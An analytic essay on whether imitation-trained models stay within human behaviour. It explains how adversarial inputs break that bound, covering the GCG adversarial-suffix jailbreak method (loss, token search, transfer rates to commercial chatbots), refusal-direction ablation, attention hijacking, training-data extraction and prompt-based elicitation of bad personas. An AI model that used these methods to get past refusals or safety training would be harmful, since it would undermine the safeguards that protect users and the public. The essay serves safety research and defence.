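# Adversarial inputs that drive imitation-trained models outside the human range of behaviour

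## What is claimed about imitators, and what is an adversarial input?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to act from recordings of someone else acting. Engineers collect examples of what a demonstrator did in various situations and train the model until its output in those situations resembles the demonstrator's. Nobody writes down a goal for the model or scores its attempts. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) list uses including a 1988 self-driving experiment, helicopter flight, and present-day robot control and text generation. They say the method spread because it is often easy to show a robot how to grasp an object but hard to write a formula that rewards good grasping.

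An imitator is a model trained to reproduce what people would write or do in a given context. Because it copies people, some researchers expect it to stay within the range of human behaviour, which they count in favour of its safety. Adversarial inputs cast doubt on this expectation. These are inputs that someone has picked, often by automated search, because they make a model fail. Examples include a string of gibberish that gets a chatbot to comply with a request it normally refuses, and a slightly altered camera image that makes a robot fail at its task.

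### Imitation as prediction

Mathematically, an imitator is a conditional probability distribution. Given a context $x$ (a camera image, or the text so far), the model computes $\pi(a \mid x)$, the probability of each action $a$ (a turn of the steering wheel, or the next word), and acts by drawing from this distribution. If the drivers in a set of recordings brake at an amber light seven times in ten and drive on the other three, a perfect imitator gives braking a probability of 0.7 and driving on 0.3. These probabilities don't depend on which action is wiser, so the imitator repeats the drivers' bad habit of driving on as often as they do.

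Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to fit such a distribution. It is supervised training of a policy (a rule that maps observations to actions) to output the demonstrator's action for each observation. Given $n$ recorded pairs $(x_i, a_i)$, the usual version looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(a_i \mid x_i).$$

Because of the logarithm, the sum falls sharply when the model gives a very low probability to what the demonstrator did. If the model gave that action a probability of 0.7, the pair adds −0.36 to the sum; if it gave 0.01, the pair adds −4.6. In the amber-light case, the sum is highest when the model gives braking a probability of exactly 0.7. The procedure does not require a skilled demonstrator, and Foster and colleagues stress that they do not assume one.

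Language models start from the same recipe. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the short strings that serve as building blocks, and the model then learns the distribution of each token given all the tokens before it. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts the aim of this stage plainly, as a model that outputs human-like text, and traces the idea back to Markov and Shannon. As Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out, next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning. The context is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the world's only reaction is to append it. The probability of a passage of $H$ tokens after a prompt $x$ is then a product of single steps:

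$$\pi(a_{1:H} \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid x, a_{1:h-1}).$$

An imitator can go wrong here without an adversary, because the training sum covers only contexts that demonstrators reached, but in use the model's own actions produce the next context. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, after which the robot sees something that no demonstration contains. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states more generally that a policy can have a low error on the states its demonstrator visited and a large one on the states it visits itself. Ahmed and Begum report in *TAIL-Safe* that recent robot policies still often fail even in conditions like those of their training, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

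### The argument for a human bound

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues from this picture of imitation that an advanced imitator is unlikely to seize control and let everyone die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would therefore be easy to tell apart from any person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, and an advanced one will probably come close. Cohen and Hutter use this argument mainly to place the burden of proof on anyone who predicts disaster, who must show carefully, at every step, how optimization towards a harmless target would lead to it.

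Their conclusion is about extinction, but the same argument applies to any act that no person would commit, since that act, like world takeover, would be poor imitation. The general claim, the human bound, is that an imitator does nothing, or almost nothing, that the people it imitates would not do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already proved a related formal result for a learner that can still consult its demonstrator.

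People who want very capable systems see the same bound as a drawback. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that imitation learning "maxes out at around human performance", though in the same passage it counted the method among the less risky ones. That remark is about skill, whereas Cohen and Hutter's argument is about conduct, so either claim could be false while the other is true.

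Not everyone accepts the argument. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) worried that a model fitted to human decisions might acquire a planning process that only approximates the human one and is dangerous where it differs. Adversarial inputs raise a separate difficulty with the premise that an advanced imitator imitates well. Cohen and Hutter describe training on historical contexts paired with historical actions, followed by deployment in arbitrary contexts. The training sum measures imitation only on the historical contexts, so good imitation in arbitrary ones is a further assumption. That assumption is reasonable while new contexts resemble old ones, but much less so once somebody has searched for a context in which imitation fails.

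Most of the six counterarguments that Cohen and Hutter rebut concern a subroutine inside the imitator that takes over its output to pursue its own goals. None concerns an input found by search. The closest concerns a prompt that deliberately opens a story about a superintelligence. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author of such a story would not know how to take over the real world, so a faithful continuation would contain no working plan. That seems right for an ordinary prompt, but it does not cover a prompt after which the model no longer continues the text as a human author would.

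### Inputs chosen to make a model fail

An adversarial input is an input chosen, by search or by a person, because it makes the model fail. A blurred photograph that happens to confuse an image classifier is an adversarial input only if someone picks it out of a million for that reason. NIST (2025), the United States' standards institute, defines a narrower term, "adversarial example", in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as a modified input that stays close to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. Requiring closeness to an original suits images, but it would exclude a paragraph of nonsense tokens or a strange but legal sequence of moves in a board game. NIST also distinguishes such attacks from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself. An adversarial input changes only what goes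 into the trained model.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how small changes to the input would shift the output, then use those calculations to find an input that makes the model fail. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and typically works by sending inputs and reading the outputs. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that every customer has. It says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. FAR.AI instead reserves "black box" for attackers with only general knowledge of the system and calls query access "gray box", a term NIST uses for partial knowledge of the model or its data.

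Adversarial inputs can come from someone other than the user. Users attack models directly by typing prompts that get past their refusals. But developers also connect language models to web browsers, company databases and command lines, and a model that reads a web page takes the page's text into its context. The page's author then controls part of the input without opening a conversation with the model. Security researchers call an attack made this way indirect prompt injection.

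Another AI system can also supply adversarial inputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* mainly discusses arrangements in which helper models train or check a more powerful main model, which may then gain from exploiting the helpers' mistakes. In one such proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, copies of an imitator question one another to solve problems that a single copy could not. FAR.AI worries that one adversarial sub-question could corrupt answers throughout the tree of questions.

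Adversarial inputs can also arise without anyone intending an attack. FAR.AI notes that in practice the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Suppose a developer trains an imitator of human judges, uses it to score a second model's answers, and trains the second model to score highly. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score. Some high-scoring answers may be ones that the imitator approves but a real judge would reject. Each of these is an adversarial input to the imitator, found by the developer's own training process.

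All of this matters because a guarantee about typical inputs is much weaker than a guarantee about every input. Let $e(x)$ be an imitator's error on input $x$, running from 0, where its distribution over actions equals the human one, to 1, where the two have nothing in common. An average-case guarantee limits

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\,[e(x)],$$

the error averaged over inputs drawn from a stated distribution $\mu$. A worst-case guarantee limits

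$$\max_{x \in S} e(x),$$

the largest error on any input in the permitted set $S$. Take a million equally likely contexts, with perfect imitation on all but one and complete failure on the last. The average error is one in a million and the worst-case error is 1. A user who meets contexts at random will almost never see the failure, while an attacker has to find it only once and can then repeat it at will. Inputs to which $\mu$ gives no probability are worse still, because the average would not change if the model failed on every one of them.

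Imitation training aims for a good match on average. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines behaviour cloning as minimizing the average loss over the demonstrations. Rohatgi and colleagues start from a convergence result in which the learned distribution approaches the true one as data accumulate. That result holds for contexts drawn from one fixed distribution, and it requires that some setting of the model could match the true distribution exactly.

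A worst-case guarantee covers only the inputs in $S$. That set might contain every image within a small distance of a real photograph, every string of up to twenty tokens, or every legal sequence of moves. FAR.AI's best guess in 2023 was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every machine-learning system then solving a non-trivial task. This was a judgement based on the record of broken defences, not a proof, but if it is even roughly right, $e(x)$ can be large somewhere in most sets anyone would care about.

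### Which of the attacked systems imitate anyone

Experimenters have tried adversarial inputs on very different systems, and the human bound applies to only some of them.

The human bound applies to pure imitators, which include robot policies cloned from demonstrations and base language models, trained only to predict the next token of human text. A language model that then undergoes supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers is still a pure imitator, because this stage applies the same objective to a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats both stages as predominantly imitation. The bound fails for a chosen input if that input makes one of these models act as no person would.

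Developers make most of the chatbots and agents that people use by taking a base model and training it further with reinforcement learning. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the model writes a response token by token, the response receives a reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-reward sequences more probable. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from a program that checks whether the final answer is correct, as in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (2025). Neither source rewards the model for resembling a person. The only remaining element of imitation is a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents held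 near a purely predictive base in this way, and the frontier models of 2026 still belong to this class.

Attacks on chatbots are harder to interpret because developers add most of a chatbot's tendency to refuse after the imitation stage. An input that removes the refusal may leave the model writing something that many people would write. In that case, the attack has overcome the later training and moved the model back towards human text. Cohen and Hutter do not extend their argument to long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible, and they single out reinforcement learning as a source of the danger they think imitation avoids.

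Game agents such as AlphaZero and the Go program KataGo learn by playing against themselves, with winning as the reward, rather than by imitating anyone, and they far exceed human skill. FAR.AI's researchers chose Go because they expected it to be an unusually hard target. The game is zero-sum, so the whole purpose of the training is to withstand opponents, and the programs also search ahead through possible moves before they play. The researchers still found opponents that beat KataGo. This defeat cannot count against the human bound, which covers only imitators, but it does count against the hope that a sufficiently skilled system will have no glaring weaknesses.

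## When does an imitator's behaviour count as outside the human range?

Whether an imitator's behaviour counts as outside the human range depends on which human behaviour it is compared with. Suppose a language model refuses a request for instructions on making a poison, but writes them out when someone adds a string of gibberish to the request. This is within the range of everything people write, since people have written such instructions. It is arguably outside the range of what people would write in reply to this particular message, since gibberish would not change a person's mind. A third possible comparison is with what people are able to achieve.

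### Outputs, responses and skill

Let $P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a member of the imitated population produces $y$ in context $x$, and let $P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for the model. An output $y$ lies in the range of outputs if there is some context $x'$ for which

$$P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x') \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small threshold below which a probability counts as negligible. The context $x'$ can be very unlike the model's own. An insult lies in the range of outputs because people insult each other in quarrels, and it stays in that range when a model directs it at a customer who asked about a refund. With long texts, $y$ has to stand for a kind of text, such as "working instructions for picking a lock". Any exact page of prose is so improbable that the threshold would otherwise exclude nearly everything people write.

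The range of responses keeps the context fixed. For a given $x$, the model stays within it if every $y$ satisfies

$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) \le k \, P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)$$

for some agreed number $k \ge 1$. Setting $k = 1$ forces the two distributions to coincide, and larger values allow some slack. If drivers go through an amber light three times in ten, a model held to $k = 2$ may do so up to six times in ten. If one clerk in ten thousand would give out a customer's password in reply to a certain email, a model held to $k = 10$ gives it out at most once in a thousand. And if no clerk ever would, the right-hand side is zero whatever $k$ is, so the model never does it either. Most of the appeal of the human bound comes from that zero.

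A model that stays in the range of responses also stays in the range of outputs, for suitable thresholds, because if it produces $y$ with probability $p$, people in the same context produce $y$ with probability at least $p/k$. The converse is false, as the example of the insulted customer shows.

The range of skill concerns performance, such as how many digits someone can remember or how well they play Go, and the natural test is to compare the model's score with people's scores. FAR.AI's remark that imitation learning tops out at around human performance is already wrong for one skill, even without an adversary. Language models now predict text far more accurately than people do, which Oh and Linzen (2026) attribute to larger training data and to stronger memory, both for training examples and for the text just read. Models can pass the human level here because the training objective rewards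 predicting the text of every author in the data, which no single author can do well. Imitation sets a human standard only for writing like a person, which is a separate skill from predicting what people write.

### Harmful instructions after gibberish

We can now apply both formulas to the poison request, where $x$ is the request, $s$ is the added string and $y$ is the instructions. The string is an adversarial suffix, which attackers usually find by automated search.

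Some people do write the instructions $y$, such as a toxicologist writing for colleagues or a malicious author writing a manual, so $y$ is within the human range of outputs. Whether it is within the human range of responses depends on $P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x + s)$, the probability that a person complies on receiving the request $x$ with the gibberish string $s$ attached. A person who would refuse the plain request would presumably refuse this one too, and might ask what the string meant. Suppose one person in a thousand complies, with or without the string, while the model complies one time in a thousand without it and nine times in ten with it. The ratio of model to human probability is then 1 for the plain request and 900 for the altered one. Reading the instructions alone would not reveal this difference, since they could match what the toxicologist wrote word for word.

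Anyone who looks only at $y$ can fairly say that the model did nothing non-human. This reading undermines the safety claim that a model is harmless as long as it stays within what humans do, because humans do harmful things and the model reproduced one of them. It does not affect Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction, because their argument concerns an act that no person has committed in any context.

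Anyone who looks at the input and output together can say, just as fairly, that the mapping is non-human. On this reading, a model that imitates careful people won't necessarily be as careful as they are. A company that replaces its clerks with such a model is relying on it to be as careful. The company has some idea of what fools a clerk, such as a forged letter or a plausible story on the phone, and has built its procedures around that experience, but it has no such experience with meaningless strings. Every copy of the model also shares the same weakness, whereas a strange weakness in one clerk is limited to that clerk.

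The second reading also bears on Cohen and Hutter's argument, though less directly. A ratio of 900 means the imitation is very poor, so for an input like this one their conclusion needs other support. Part of that support is their claim that human authors do not know how to take over the real world.

For a model that acts over many steps, $y$ also has to be the whole course of action if the test for outputs is to exclude a catastrophe. People send emails, rent servers and transfer money every day, so each of these steps passes the test on its own, but a long series of them can add up to something no person would carry out.

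Published attacks on chatbots are imperfect evidence for the second reading, because chatbots learn most of their refusals after the imitation stage. Clearer evidence would be a model that was trained only on people who refuse, but complies when an adversarial suffix is added to the prompt.

### Which people the model imitates

So far, $P_{\text{human}}$ in both formulas has stood for some fixed population. A base language model imitates everyone whose text is in its training data, including propagandists and fraudsters. The text it is continuing therefore sets the subject and also gives evidence about which sort of author is writing. A prompt that reads like a fraudster's work makes a fraudster's continuation more probable.

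Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this observation into a theorem. They write the distribution of a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the probability of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. One can think of the components as groups of authors. Each sentence $s_j$ of a prompt then changes the odds between the two groups by Bayes' rule:

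$$\frac{\Pr(- \mid s_1, \dots, s_n)}{\Pr(+ \mid s_1, \dots, s_n)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{P_-(s_j \mid s_1, \dots, s_{j-1})}{P_+(s_j \mid s_1, \dots, s_{j-1})}.$$

Suppose a bad author starts with odds of one to a million, and the attacker writes sentences that are each ten times more likely under that author than under the others. Six sentences multiply the odds by $10^6$, making them even. A seventh raises them to ten to one in favour of the bad author, and an eighth to a hundred to one.

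The theorem needs a way to measure behaviour, so Wolf and colleagues assume a score for every sentence that runs from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They make three further assumptions. The weight $\alpha$ is greater than zero. The ill-behaved component has an average score of at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever prompt comes first. And the two components are distinguishable, which means that in text drawn from $P_-$ the logarithm of each new sentence's likelihood ratio averages more than some $\beta > 0$. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt of

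$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the whole model's average score falls below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. In other words, the model behaves almost as badly as its worst component.

For the author with odds of one in a million, $\beta$ is about $\log 10$, and the first term gives the same six sentences as before. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ adds one more and the constant adds 0.6, so eight sentences are enough. Because the weight enters through a logarithm, the attacker would need only three more sentences if further training made the bad author a thousand times rarer.

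Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If the developer starts every conversation with a fixed text that encourages good behaviour, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of that text. In a multi-turn conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, and the attacker must write enough to outweigh them. If the developer samples $n$ answers and shows only the best, the extra length grows with $\log n$. In the example, picking the best of a thousand answers again means the attacker must write about three more sentences.

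Wolf and colleagues tested how well this describes a real model. Nobody knows how to extract the components of a trained model, so they made a stand-in for $P_-$ by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on statements that express a disagreeable character. They sampled sentences from the stand-in and fed them to the ordinary chat model, which stopped behaving agreeably after about three sentences. A default prompt encouraging good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. Across the behaviours they tried, which included hostility to immigration, they estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ to be between 18 and 30, which means a prior weight between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They estimated $\beta$ to be between 5 and 20 per sentence.

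Those numbers are only as reliable as the stand-in. I trust the overall pattern, a collapse over a few sentences, more than any estimate of how rare the bad authors are.

The assumption that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt is also not true of any person, and Wolf and colleagues leave open how closely real models resemble such a mixture. Base models, which are trained only to imitate, could be prompted into bad behaviour in the same way. Their estimated $\beta$ was about a fifth of the chat model's, which led Wolf and colleagues to conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

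The prompts in these experiments are coherent text. The attacker writes what a bad author would write, and the model continues as that author would. A perfect imitator of the whole population would do the same, because whoever wrote six hateful sentences is the person most likely to write the seventh. The model's distribution can therefore equal the human one exactly, with $k = 1$, while the attacker still gets the worst text that any author in the data would write.

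We can infer very little from the human bound until we specify the population. The hateful seventh sentence is ordinary imitation if the population is everyone who writes on the web, but if it is a company's support staff, the sentence falls outside the range of responses and probably outside the range of outputs too. The bound is more informative for a robot cloned from one careful demonstrator than for a base language model, because the robot's training data includes no bad demonstrator that an input could make it imitate.

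### Inputs that no one has encountered

For many adversarial inputs, $P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)$ has no clear value. A conditional probability is a ratio,

$$P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{human}}(x, y)}{P_{\text{human}}(x)},$$

and if $x$ never occurs in human text, both parts are zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty tokens, so any training set omits nearly all of them. An optimized suffix is almost certainly one of the missing strings.

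One way to define the human range for an input $x$ is to show $x$ to a sample of people and record what they do. An experimenter could then test the claim about gibberish by counting how many people comply with a request only when it ends in a meaningless string. The result depends on the instructions, though. People told to answer as a helpful assistant would ask for clarification, while people told to continue the document might take the string for a corrupted file and type more gibberish. A base model that also typed more gibberish would be imitating the second group well.

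Extrapolating from similar contexts in the data is less satisfactory, because someone has to decide which contexts are similar. Training already builds one such judgement of similarity into the model. If we treated the model's output as what a human would do, every model would be a perfect imitator by definition.

### Nonsense and copied text from ChatGPT

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes an attack on ChatGPT that used a plain English request to repeat the word "poem" forever. ChatGPT repeated the word several hundred times and then drifted into other text. Much of that text was nonsense, and a small fraction was copied directly from the training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the model drifted this way almost every time, and the attack made it emit training data 150 times more often than in normal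 use.

ChatGPT is not a pure imitator, but the attack was meant to make it fall back from its chatbot training to its original language-modelling objective. Its output is therefore some evidence about the underlying imitator.

The nonsense is the best candidate for something outside the range of outputs. But proving that it falls outside would mean ruling out every context in which a person might type it, and people do type nonsense, as jokes or by leaning on a keyboard. Web data also contains spam, server logs and badly decoded files, so a model can reproduce its data faithfully and still write text that no person composed. The range of outputs is so wide that an observer can rarely show that an imitator has left it.

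The copied passages are within the range of outputs because they come from the training data, but they are outside the range of responses. A person asked to repeat a word would get bored and stop, rather than start reciting a web page. Most people also could not recite long passages word for word from memory.

### Superhuman recall in a model of human behaviour

Psychology offers a better-measured case, because experimenters have recorded what people do in the relevant contexts. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 participants made more than ten million choices. The training loss counted only the tokens that recorded a participant's response, so the fine-tuning was behaviour cloning with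 the participants as demonstrators.

Centaur imitates people well on ordinary tests. For participants left out of the training data, its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 per response, against 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. This means it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the participant's actual choice, while the specialised models assigned about 57%. It outperformed them in all but one experiment. When Binz and colleagues let it play a two-option gambling task on its own, it scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8. It also kept its accuracy when the story in a familiar task changed from spaceships to magic carpets.

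Binz and colleagues also checked for non-human behaviour. In a study where people predicted other players' moves in economic games, Centaur predicted human players with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent with only 35%, much as the original participants had. The test is sensible, but it has the same format as the experiments Centaur was built to reproduce.

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, instead changed the test materials to see whether the model would fail. In one test, digit span, a participant reads or hears a list of digits and repeats it. People manage about seven digits, but Centaur often recalled 256 correctly, as Bowers wrote in a comment under Mayo's *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). Peters (2025), in *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 18*, adds that it recalled lists of up to 64 digits perfectly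 and that it retained either a whole list or none of it, which is not how people forget. In a reaction-time task, Centaur responded accurately while reporting whatever reaction time the experimenters requested, even one millisecond.

The digit result shows how the three ranges differ. Anyone can copy 256 digits from a sheet of paper, so the output is human. Laboratory participants cannot recall that many from memory, so both the response and the skill are outside the range of the people Centaur imitates. Competitors in memory championships have recalled longer lists after years of practice, so even the range of skill depends on the chosen population. But no person in any context can make an accurate key press one millisecond after the signal. A model that really acted at that speed would be outside all three ranges, but Centaur only writes down the reaction time.

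Bowers and colleagues attribute the failures to the model's lack of basic human constraints. A language model can copy from the whole list in its context, and nothing in its design limits it to seven items. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more broadly that Centaur could probably fit any data with statistical regularities, whether or not humans produced the data. Human limits can therefore come only from the training examples, and there is little reason to expect an imitator to stay within a limit in situations the examples do not cover.

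Bowers and colleagues also instructed the model to have perfect memory. This test is easier to dismiss than the one with a longer list, because a participant given that instruction might well play along as far as they could, while a longer list is a much milder change. In a separate evaluation, Musslick (2025) judged Centaur a significant step towards predicting human behaviour but not yet a reliable simulator of participants.

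Bowers and his colleagues submitted their critique to *Nature*, which had published Centaur. According to Bowers, the editor declined it partly on the ground that nobody should expect the model to replicate human behaviour in extreme situations. Bowers answered that it is not extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited short-term memory. The editor's standard suits psychologists' usual experiments, on which Centaur's average error is low. Bowers applied a stricter standard, and he needed only a longer list of digits to find an input on which Centaur failed it, without an automated search or access to the model's parameters.

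## How does an optimized string of gibberish make a language model comply?

The strings that get a chatbot to answer a harmful request look like scraps of words, code and punctuation run together. A program finds these strings, which a person would not think of, by search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient, the search method on which many later attacks build. The program leaves the user's request unchanged and alters only the text placed after it, called an adversarial suffix.

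### How the search works

The search needs a number to improve. The probability that the model writes one particular set of harmful instructions would be a poor choice, because a model can comply in many different words and each request would need its own target. Zou and colleagues aimed at the opening of the reply instead. Let $x$ be the request, $s$ the suffix and $t$ an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The program looks for the suffix that minimizes

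$$L(s) = -\log \pi(t \mid x + s).$$

The idea is that a model that starts by agreeing will usually go on to do what was asked. The restatement of the request keeps the model on the subject. Without it, the program could make "Sure" more likely with a suffix that instructs the model to ignore the request and tell a joke.

Minimizing $L$ is hard because tokens are discrete. It would be easy if the suffix were an image, since each pixel can change by a tiny amount and the gradient (the rate at which $L$ changes with each pixel) gives the direction in which to change it. A token can only be replaced with a different token, and even a short suffix has far too many possible combinations to try them all. Earlier automated searches had mostly failed against chatbots, which Zou and colleagues attributed largely to this discreteness.

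Their method uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. A model receives each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token's place in the vocabulary. The model's arithmetic would also work on fractions, so the program can use the gradient to estimate how much $L$ would fall if any other token took a given place in the suffix. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The program therefore runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps, keeps the one that gives the lowest $L$, and repeats. Nothing in this loop favours readable text, so the result is usually gibberish. Computing the gradients requires the model's parameters, so the search is a white-box attack.

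For a suffix that serves many requests, the program minimizes the sum of the losses over a set of them:

$$\sum_{j} L_j(s) = -\sum_{j} \log \pi(t_j \mid x_j + s).$$

The search minimises the sum of the losses over many requests, so it favours tokens that push the model towards agreement whatever the request is over tokens that lower the loss on only one request and raise it on the others. When the sum also includes the losses of several models, the search favours suffixes that exploit something the models share.

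### Success rates since 2023

Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones. Vicuna 7B, an open chatbot, complied with 98% of them and Llama 2 7B Chat with 84%. The best earlier method did equally well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2.

They then sent suffixes optimized on open models to commercial chatbots whose parameters they did not have. The table shows the percentage of 388 harmful requests that each chatbot complied with.

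| Chatbot | Request alone | With an instruction to begin "Sure, here's" | With at least one of several optimized suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.0 |

The last column overstates how well a single suffix works, because it counts a success if any of several suffixes worked. For PaLM 2, the experimenters also sampled eight replies and counted a success if any of them complied. The best single suffix optimized on Vicuna alone worked on GPT-4 about a third of the time.

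Zou and colleagues suspected that the attack succeeded so often on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a model and another trained to copy it. More generally, models trained on similar text may share weaknesses. But late in one search, the suffix's success on the commercial models fell while it kept improving on the models it was optimized for.

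Those chatbots are now old, and suffixes seem to transfer much less well to newer ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimized suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for a related task in which the attacker wants an AI agent to follow planted instructions. The suffixes succeeded in 24 to 30% of cases on the 235-billion-parameter model of the same family, and in about 22% on a version of that model that reasons at length before answering. They succeeded in fewer than 2% of cases on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025, and in up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because these suffixes were optimized on a different model, the results don't show whether a search with access to GPT-5's own parameters would find one that works.

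Reasoning before answering changes the attack but doesn't reliably stop it. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) ran the search on open models of up to 20 billion parameters and found that an attacker can exploit the reasoning too, especially in coding tasks, where harmful intent is harder to spot. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trained models to reason about safety and then aimed the search at that reasoning. The attack produced several kinds of abnormal reasoning, but a model could still give a safe final answer after its reasoning stopped making sense.

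Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Many experimenters count any reply without a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success, even though the reply may contain nothing harmful. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks* warns that this method greatly overstates how often the attack works.

### What the suffix does inside the model

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, which it updates layer by layer. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a chatbot, a few fixed template tokens separate the user's message from the reply, and the model predicts the first word of its reply from the activation vector at the last of these tokens.

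Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in these activations. They ran 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted:

$$r = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Writing $\hat r$ for $r$ scaled to length one, they removed this direction from every activation $a$ by computing

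$$a' = a - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} a),$$

which leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The models then complied with many harmful requests. Adding $r$ had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, asked for the health benefits of yoga, refused on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

A suffix could therefore work by keeping activations from pointing along $r$. Arditi and colleagues tested this with one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests on their own, with the suffix, and with random strings of the same length. Activations at the last token pointed strongly along $r$ for the requests on their own and with random strings, but with the optimized suffix they looked much like the activations for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to $r$ normally attended to the words of the request, but attended to the optimized suffix when it was present.

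Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, examined this capture of attention on a much larger scale, mostly in Gemma 2 2B, for which they generated 1,200 suffixes. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens in a sample of 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes only occasionally made a difference. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones turned most of the failures into successes.

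They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to what attention adds at the last template token. Optimized suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten ones that tell the model to cooperate, while the request's contribution fell almost to zero. If the request hardly affects the activations that determine whether the model refuses, changing the request should make little difference, which helps explain why one suffix can work on many requests. Across 350 suffixes, those that captured more attention tended to work on more requests, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.55.

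The suffix cannot remove the request from the model altogether, because the model still answers it. The tokens of the reply can presumably still attend to the request, so the suffix may only need to capture attention when the model would begin to refuse.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the finding to build a defence, which weakens the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens. It cut the success rate of a set of attacks from 60% to 9% in Gemma 2, 16% in Qwen 2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1, while scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 points. This is good evidence that the capture of attention helps cause compliance, at least in small models.

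The claim that refusal depends on a single direction has less support. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them had similar effects. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes a result by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for the harmfulness of a request and another for refusing it. This may settle a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues mention. They found that suffixes heavily suppress the refusal direction, whereas an earlier study had found that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be right if a suffix stops the refusal but leaves the information about harm in place.

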